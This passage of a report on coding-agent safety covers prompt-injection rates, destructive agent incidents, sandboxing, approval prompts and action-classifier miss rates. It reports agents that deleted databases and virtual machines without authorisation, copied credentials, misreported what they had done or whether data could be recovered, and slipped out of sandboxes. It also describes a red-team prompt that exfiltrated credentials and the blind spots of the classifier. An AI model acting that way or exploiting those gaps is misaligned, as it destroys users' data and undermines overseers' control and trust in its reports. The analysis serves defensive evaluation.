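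The relevant attack success rate depends on how often agents are exposed to attacks. A developer whose agent reads one poisoned web page in a year can use the single-attempt rate. A large company may run thousands of agent sessions a day, all reading files and pages that outsiders can edit, which gives a determined attacker many tries. A better model still helps this company, since halving a small single-attempt rate q roughly halves the risk over a given number of attempts. But it does not make the risk negligible, because the attacker chooses how many attempts to make.

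The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The model's resistance in one setting therefore did not predict its resistance in the other, and a coding agent can move between the two when it opens a browser to check its work.

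Opus 4.6 is also the model that deleted PocketOS's database, with no attacker involved. A model that is nearly impossible to hijack while coding can still do serious damage by misjudging what its user wants.

### Destructive actions that nobody requested

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's evaluation for this problem measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destroying data, on a scale where 1 is best.

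OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's changes intact. The next table combines its results with those OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided (April) | Overwrites avoided (July) | Own changes perfectly undone | User's work preserved while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
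| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | – | – |

The first column mostly rises, with the biggest jump at the model that OpenAI trained specifically for that task. That model did worse than its predecessor at undoing its own changes, so the training did not carry over to a closely related task. GPT-5.6 Sol then did worse on overwrites. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi called this decline "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

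OpenAI tested and shipped earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. Those instructions may account for some of the earlier models' good scores, and so for part of the drop. The drop of 0.05 is also modest, given that GPT-5.5's own score moved from 0.90 to 0.88 between the two system cards. The evaluation deliberately puts the user's changes in the way of Sol's work, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that Sol overwrites somebody's work in a sixth of ordinary tasks.

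Within the GPT-5.6 family, more capable models were safer. Sol scored 0.83, the cheaper Terra 0.81 and the smallest, Luna, 0.73. We would expect this if many overwrites are honest mistakes.

Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Unnecessary refusals also fell, which makes the result more convincing, because a model can avoid destructive actions by refusing tasks. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, and that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

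### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

In the undo test, GPT-5.5 perfectly removed its own changes and left the user's in place in about half the runs, so it can do the task but not reliably. A demonstration would show a successful run, but someone who asks for this every day needs to know how often the model falls short.

GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 is also uneven. The perfect score nearly tripled, from 0.18 to 0.52, while the score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If a perfect result requires leaving the user's work intact, as seems likely, GPT-5.4 often spared the user's work but failed to clean up all of its own. GPT-5.5 mostly fixed that failure, but it still failed to preserve the user's work, which is the failure that harms the user, almost as often as GPT-5.4 did.

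OpenAI's July evaluation shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It counts overwrites, and also measures how often a model both avoids them and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 0.44 on this combined measure. Dividing that score by each model's score for avoidance alone shows that GPT-5.5 completed the task correctly in 50% of the runs in which it overwrote nothing, and Sol in 53%. Sol was very slightly better at completing the task but somewhat more likely to overwrite other people's work, and these differences cancel out in the combined score.

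Reliability matters more in long tasks, as it does under repeated attacks, because each action or attack is another chance for the agent to cause harm. If errors are independent, an agent that acts safely 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action over 1,000 actions.

### When persistence overrides permission

Evaluations with planted edits cover one kind of accident. To look for others, OpenAI takes the beginnings of real internal coding sessions and has an old and a new model each continue them. Another model simulates the results of their tool calls, and a monitoring model grades the severity of their actions from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 means actions that are part of a broader misaligned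 plan, which OpenAI has seen only in artificial tests of the monitor.

The simulation is fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick out the real session from a pair, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time. The monitor is good at detecting the kinds of misbehavior described in its instructions, and flagged 97.6% of a small set of known severity-3 cases. When OpenAI removed some types of misbehavior from those instructions, the monitor still detected most cases of them but graded fewer than half as severity 3. Counts of severe actions may therefore miss new kinds of misbehavior, the kinds a new model is most likely to introduce.

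In April, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both took severity-3 actions in 0.01% of the turns that the monitor graded. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in the simulation and in actual use by staff, although the absolute rate remained low. In one session, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to a different machine to get the job running again.

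The first case resembles the wrongly chosen job in Anthropic's incident log, and the second closely resembles the PocketOS deletion. OpenAI attributes most such behavior to the model being eager to finish and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is partly the cause, and it has seen stronger effects when instructions emphasize persistence. It advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly on long tasks.

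The next model, GPT-6 Astra, reversed the trend on OpenAI's measure. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, produced about half as many high-severity flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also says that Astra is much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needs. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that in a simulation Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust.

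Both findings can be true, because OpenAI counted all severe actions across ordinary coding work, while the institute tested for one especially serious kind. A model that takes half as many harmful actions can still cause more expected harm if those actions are bad enough.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on without checking whether the user agreed, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Inaccurate reports make overstepping more dangerous, since a user who relies on them may not learn that the model exceeded its authority.

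Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, a tendency OpenAI calls "model laziness", but worse at staying within the user's limits. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles.

A technical fault and a missing permission can look alike to an agent. A failed test and a rejected credential both produce an error message and block the task. Users want the agent to work around the failed test but stop at the rejected credential, so training that simply rewards finishing will tend to reinforce working around both. OpenAI's work on user edits suggests that targeted training can teach a model to respect a particular limit, but GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results on the undo test suggest that this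 training may not carry over to other limits. A team that changes models because of a higher coding score would need to test separately whether the new model still stops when it lacks permission.

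## What can sandboxes and permissions guarantee?

A sandbox or a narrow permission can guarantee that particular actions fail, such as writing outside the project folder or contacting an unknown server, even if the model does not stop when it lacks permission. Changing the model does not weaken this guarantee. But the guarantee depends on somebody having built the boundary correctly and switched it on, and it does not prevent the mistakes an agent can make inside the boundary.

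### How the operating system confines a command

Every command starts a process, which is a running program with its own set of rights. A process normally has the same rights as its user, so a coding agent can delete any file that its user can delete. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's Codex starts each command with fewer rights. Any program the command starts inherits the restrictions, as does anything that program starts.

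Without this inheritance, a sandbox would be of little use, because an agent's command often starts other programs. A command that runs the tests, for example, may start many, including scripts the agent has just written. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, points out that the harness can inspect a command before it runs but cannot follow what happens after that command starts another program. A harness rule against a named command can therefore miss the same operation inside a script. But the operating system handles every request to open a file or a connection, whichever program makes it.

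macOS has a built-in tool for such restrictions, Seatbelt, and Linux users can install one called bubblewrap. Wiesen found nothing suitable on Windows, so until OpenAI built its own sandbox, Codex users there had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without limits. His first version restricted file changes properly, but it blocked the network only by changing settings that programs are supposed to consult. Malicious code could ignore those settings, and so would some harmless programs. The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account unless the user has allowed network access. The first design had the same weakness as a written instruction to a model, because it worked only on programs that complied.

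### Why file limits and network limits need each other

By default, Codex and Claude Code let commands change files only in the project folder and a few other places, but let them read almost any file on the computer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that this includes files holding passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them. Newer versions of Claude Code have a separate setting for protecting credentials, but someone has to list which credentials to protect.

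In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested address against a list of allowed ones and makes the connection if the address is listed. If it isn't, Claude Code prompts the user or, where an administrator has locked the list, refuses the connection. Codex is stricter by default and runs with network access turned off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

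Either limit alone is easy to get around, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent with restricted files and an open network could send every secret it can read to an attacker. An agent with a restricted network and open files could alter the programs and settings that other software on the computer relies on, and regain network access through them. NVIDIA's three mandatory controls accordingly cover both:

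- Block network connections except to known addresses, so that an attacker can neither receive data nor control the machine remotely.
- Block changes to files outside the project folder, which attackers could use to get out of the sandbox or to keep their access after the session ends.
- Block changes to configuration files everywhere, including in the project folder, because these files can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox.

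NVIDIA wants the third block to hold even if a user would approve lifting it. It recommends limits on reading files but does not require them, presumably because a secret does less harm if the agent cannot send it anywhere. But the agent can still use the secret at any allowed address. The PocketOS agent took its token from an unrelated file, which these default file limits would have let it read, and a project hosted at Railway may well need to allow Railway's address.

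It is safer to keep the secret out of the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent gets a limited credential that works only with a special proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks this credential and confirms that the code is going to the agreed branch before it adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent cannot leak the token because it never has it.

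Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands confined to the sandbox don't need separate approval. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. The agent also gets more freedom inside the sandbox. In the mode that skips prompts, most commands that delete project files run without approval, even where the agent's file-editing tool would have needed permission.

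### Containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines commands, but the agent's tools for reading and editing files, and any connections it uses to other services, run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes several ways to confine more of what the agent does.

| Option | What it confines | Kernel | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Commands and the programs they start | Shared with the computer | Low |
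| Sandbox around the whole agent | Commands, file tools and local connections | Shared with the computer | Low |
| Container | The whole development environment | Usually shared with the computer | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | Its own | High |

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls what every program may do. Programs in an ordinary container have their own files and processes but share a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let them escape the container. Anthropic calls a virtual machine the strongest separation because it has its own kernel. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends virtual machines for running code that agents write. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, chose them partly for security and partly because developers often need to run containers, which is awkward inside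 another container.

Stronger isolation can make a product less dependable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made Cowork unusable. It then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. The agent can now respond and help with the fault when the virtual machine fails, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

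### A limit that holds whatever the cause

According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run", so it covers all four causes of harmful actions. A team also needs much less evidence to trust such a limit than to trust a model's behavior. Anthropic advises users to check the sandbox by asking the agent to attempt something forbidden. One blocked attempt is good evidence that the next identical attempt will be blocked, because the operating system applies the same rule each time. One careful run by a model is only weak evidence that its next run will be careful.

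In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, the model's own judgement gave almost no protection against a malicious prompt. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee believed the email and ran the prompt. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions.

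Planted instructions almost never worked on recent Claude models in Trajectory Labs' test, where the instructions were in material the agent was reading. In this case, they came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic writes that a classifier would have found nothing unusual and that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. A newer model might refuse more often, but it would have to distrust its own user, who may have a good reason for moving credentials.

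Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic hold in this situation. The exercise tested the model, not those limits, so this conclusion rests on how the limits work. The reasoning is strong but does not apply to every sandbox. Under the default settings described above, commands could read the credentials, and Claude Code would prompt the user to approve the new address. The user, who had been fooled in this exercise, might have agreed, so the limit needs to be one the user cannot lift. Claude Code lets administrators lock the list of addresses, and NVIDIA recommends company-wide blocks that individual users cannot override.

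### Least privilege and the ability to undo

A sandbox on a developer's computer cannot protect a database elsewhere if the agent has a working connection to it, so the protection has to come from the rights attached to that connection. The principle of least privilege is to give every person and program only the access the current task requires. For example, an agent that analyses data can have permission to read a database but not change it. Claude Cowork offers three levels of access to folders on the user's computer: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. It also gives its virtual machine a token with narrow rights for one session, and the token can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access.

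Least privilege reduces the number of harmful actions that can succeed. A team needs a way to undo the rest, through snapshots (saved states of a system), delays before a deletion becomes final, or backups that the agent cannot reach. A deletion in July 2025 showed the need for both least privilege and a way to undo harmful actions.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, which hosts and runs its customers' programs. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which according to SaaStr held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Fortune reports that the agent later said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, an explanation as unreliable as the PocketOS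 agent's. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time. The app also used the same database for testing and live use, which SaaStr had not realised, so a mistake during testing could destroy live data.

The Stack was sceptical of the story. It noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts, called "production" a grand word for a hastily built project, and pointed out that Replit's documentation already described how to restore an earlier version. These doubts concern how serious the loss was and how much of it was Lemkin's fault. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development, and called this unacceptable.

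Replit then separated the two databases and now prevents its agent from directly modifying the production database. The agent can usually read live data, but only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app. Before that, Replit marks the changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for approval. The agent can still propose a structural change that destroys some live records, and then the protection depends on a person reading the warning.

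Recovery is also separate for the two databases. Replit lets users return the development database to an earlier checkpoint, together with the code, without touching production. For production, it keeps a continuous history, seven days long by default, and users can restore the database to any second within it. Users on paid plans can also schedule a full daily copy, which does not depend on that history. Restoring replaces the current data with older data, so if a team notices a deletion after three hours and goes back to the moment before it, the app loses whatever customers entered in those three hours. The default history no longer reaches back far enough if the team takes eight days to notice.

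Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the press disagreed about whether permissions or an AI agent was at fault in an outage at the company. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the events. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same rights as the engineer operating it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval.

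Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer (which shows customers what they spend) in one region, and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this incident had affected AWS was entirely false, and later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

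The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, although Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to blame the settings, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which does not rule out that Kiro made the change. The permissions made it possible to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to do so. An engineer with the same excessive access might have looked for a smaller repair. But if Amazon's explanation is right, it supports external controls, and Amazon added one after the outage by requiring a colleague's review for access to production systems.

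The outage also shows that a reversible action can still do damage. Kiro's plan included recreating the environment, yet the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Backups limit data loss, but the interruption lasts until recovery is complete.

### What passes through a working boundary

A sandbox does not stop faulty code from reaching the finished program. The agent needs write access to the project folder to do its job, and people later take the files out of the sandbox, review them and release them. Once the program is in use, a security hole written inside the strictest virtual machine is as dangerous as one written anywhere else. NVIDIA states that its guidance does not address inaccurate output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

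Data can also leave through a permitted address. An outside party reported to Anthropic that files could get out of Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own online service, which Cowork must be able to reach in order to work. The sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic now treats each allowed address as permission to use every function available there, and has changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. Teams can restrict access to their own services in this way, but they have less control over public sites. A coding agent is of limited use to many teams without access to GitHub, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing such a broad address can let data out, and that the built-in proxy does not examine the content of encrypted connections.

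Isolation has another drawback, which Anthropic says it had missed. Many companies install software on every computer to watch for suspicious behavior. When Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, this software can detect the virtual machine as one large program but not what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company could therefore reduce the damage an agent can do outside the virtual machine but be slower to notice what it does inside.

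AI agents have also defeated sandboxes outright, both at Anthropic and in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, so a sandbox's guarantee is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up well and the weak parts were those Anthropic had written itself, which favours established tools over custom ones.

The most common difficulty is probably that tight limits get in the way of useful work. In its ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a container that has no access to the user's computer and keeps no files between sessions. It can do very little damage there, but it also cannot work on a developer's project. Wiesen similarly rejected one of Windows' own isolation systems because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may need almost any tool on the machine.

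Products therefore allow exceptions, and each one weakens the guarantee. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. If it cannot start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. Some tools, such as the container program Docker, do not work inside the sandbox, so users can list commands that always run outside it with full rights. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to run it again without the sandbox. Administrators can forbid such retries. Otherwise, depending on the settings, a person or an action classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or the command runs without approval.

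## Do approval prompts and automated checks stop dangerous actions?

When an agent tries to do something its sandbox forbids, a person often decides whether to allow it, and people allow nearly everything. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier figures. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

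Even a careful reviewer could have a high approval rate, because most requests are for harmless commands. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' 39% rejection rate for plans, the outlines Claude presents before it starts work. But a developer may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. The settings people choose are better evidence of how careful they are. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. Also, 62% had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

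Even developers who check code carefully often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Respondents were most careful about letting an agent read secrets, which 21% often approved without close review, and least careful about access to the internet and connected tools (36%).

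Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than those who had not. Among those who had, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspect, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

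### Why people stop reading the prompts

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers two explanations. The first is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of using one's own judgement. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with another task, as developers usually are after delegating work to an agent.

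Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button goes against this advice because it turns a single approval into a permanent rule, even if the user clicked it out of fatigue.

In one experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gave them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some violations were apparent only from earlier steps, such as a request to send an approved recipient a file that the agent had built from data the user had said must not be sent out. Volunteers who saw a conventional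 prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% with a version that stated the combined consequence in plain words, although the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance.

The volunteers who saw the consequences took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. Time is a serious obstacle in real work. Zhao (2026) estimates in *Aegis OS* that an agent that asks before every change would interrupt its user 13 to 18 times in a 30-step task, though the paper presents a product designed to remove such prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 16 seconds, a developer has to read prompts for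 about four and a half hours to find one. Approving the other 999 without reading them would have had the same result, so people learn from experience that reading is unnecessary.

### How an action classifier decides

Anthropic's auto mode gives most approval decisions to an action classifier. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and a later release made it the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

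The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for an action, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved it. It leaves out the results because they could contain an attacker's instructions. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier can recognise, without reading the page, that the user never asked for this. A separate probe scans the results and adds a warning for the agent when something looks like a planted instruction.

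Anthropic also tried other designs. When the classifier received the explanations and results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen design has a drawback too, because the classifier cannot check many facts. If the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

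Each action first goes through a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect of this second review in March 2026.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
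|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second look makes the classifier miss more dangerous actions but raise far fewer false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. On average, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one. With the second look, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. Most of its refusals would still be false alarms, but these are tolerable because each refusal goes to the agent, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Claude Code involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

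The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

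### People and the classifier on the same commands

A 17% miss rate is worse than a careful expert's but better than having no check. To compare it with the miss rate of ordinary users, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

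Of the 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. At the rate Zhao estimates, a developer would reach 50 prompts after three or four tasks.

It seems natural to use both checks, so that a person can catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic's totals make it possible to calculate how much this would have helped.

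| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. Adding the human decision reduced this to 110, or 10.4%. Testers refused 13.6% of all commands. If the two checks failed independently, testers would have refused the same share of the classifier's 116 misses, about 16 instead of six, and the combined miss rate would have been 9.5%. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch as well, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

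The testers' low refusal rate mattered more than the weaknesses they shared with the classifier. Full independence from the classifier would have lowered the miss rate by only one and a half percentage points. A reviewer who independently caught 60% of dangerous commands would cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 4.4%. In the hypothetical team with 20 harmful actions a year, the testers alone would have let 17 through, while the classifier would have let through about two, with or without the testers.

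The testers had to answer every prompt, but showing people only the few actions a classifier considers suspicious may not make them pay more attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or deleting an old timesheet. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

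A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. A permission system that refers hard decisions back to users therefore depends on how carefully they consider each request.

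### How far to trust the 13.6%

People do not always fail at the rate Anthropic's testers did. They caught 45% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt and almost 60% in Yan's simulation. One likely reason for the difference is that unsafe requests were common in those experiments, half of the total in one and seven of 18 in the other, so participants were often reminded to look for them. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a session, which is closer to real work, where dangerous requests are probably rarer still.

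In other ways the test was less realistic. The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at risk. A developer who knows that a database is live might react to its name when a tester would not. The planted command also replaced an ordinary one at random, as far as Anthropic's description shows, so it may have had no connection with the task. That could make the command easier to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request, and may partly explain why the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands but 17% of the real overeager actions.

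Anthropic designed the experiment and makes the product that did better. It did not publish how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers refused during the sessions, and a check can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall. That probably doesn't explain the classifier's lead, because the rate of false alarms in the March results was low. An error in the set-up would also have to be very large to erase the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The finding that the classifier did better is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

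Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode's classifier may not account for the whole difference, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work, and a model graded the sessions.

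Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This recommendation is consistent with the experiment only if the reviewer makes few decisions, knows the system and has time to read, unlike someone clicking through prompts. None of these experiments tested that kind of review.

### Ambiguous instructions

The classifier did far worse in an independent test. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests ranged from exact to vague, and the researchers placed very similar targets belonging to other people or other tasks beside the ones the user had authorised. An agent running Claude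 Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through.

The classifier never checked many of the actions it missed, because edits inside the project folder skip it. In this test, the folder also contained files that recorded the state of jobs and storage, and the agent often edited them directly, partly because the usual command was unavailable. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

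Even among the actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 (70.3%) that it should have blocked, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The requests were designed to test its weakest point, deciding whether the user's words authorize acting on a particular target. The classifier also lacked the information to decide this, because a command that cancels a job looks routine whoever owns the job, and the classifier does not receive the agent's listing of jobs and owners. More exact wording from the user did not clearly reduce the misses.

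Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% do not contradict each other, because they describe different workloads. Nearly every task in their test placed a forbidden target right next to a permitted one, which is rare in ordinary coding. The test also used simulated commands and a single model as the agent. But a team that gives agents loosely worded requests on shared infrastructure works in conditions closer to this test than to Anthropic's sample. Auto mode could bring such a team little benefit. In the test, the same agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any approval.

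### Judging a command by what it does

The text of a command may not reveal its effects, which limits both a person reading an approval prompt and a classifier checking a tool call. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles the program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another.

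Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, raised a related objection to auto mode the day after Anthropic announced the new default. He could not see how any version of auto mode would detect a malicious package that looks ordinary, because the instructions to install it give no sign that it is malicious. He agreed that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

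Caper, the system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent.
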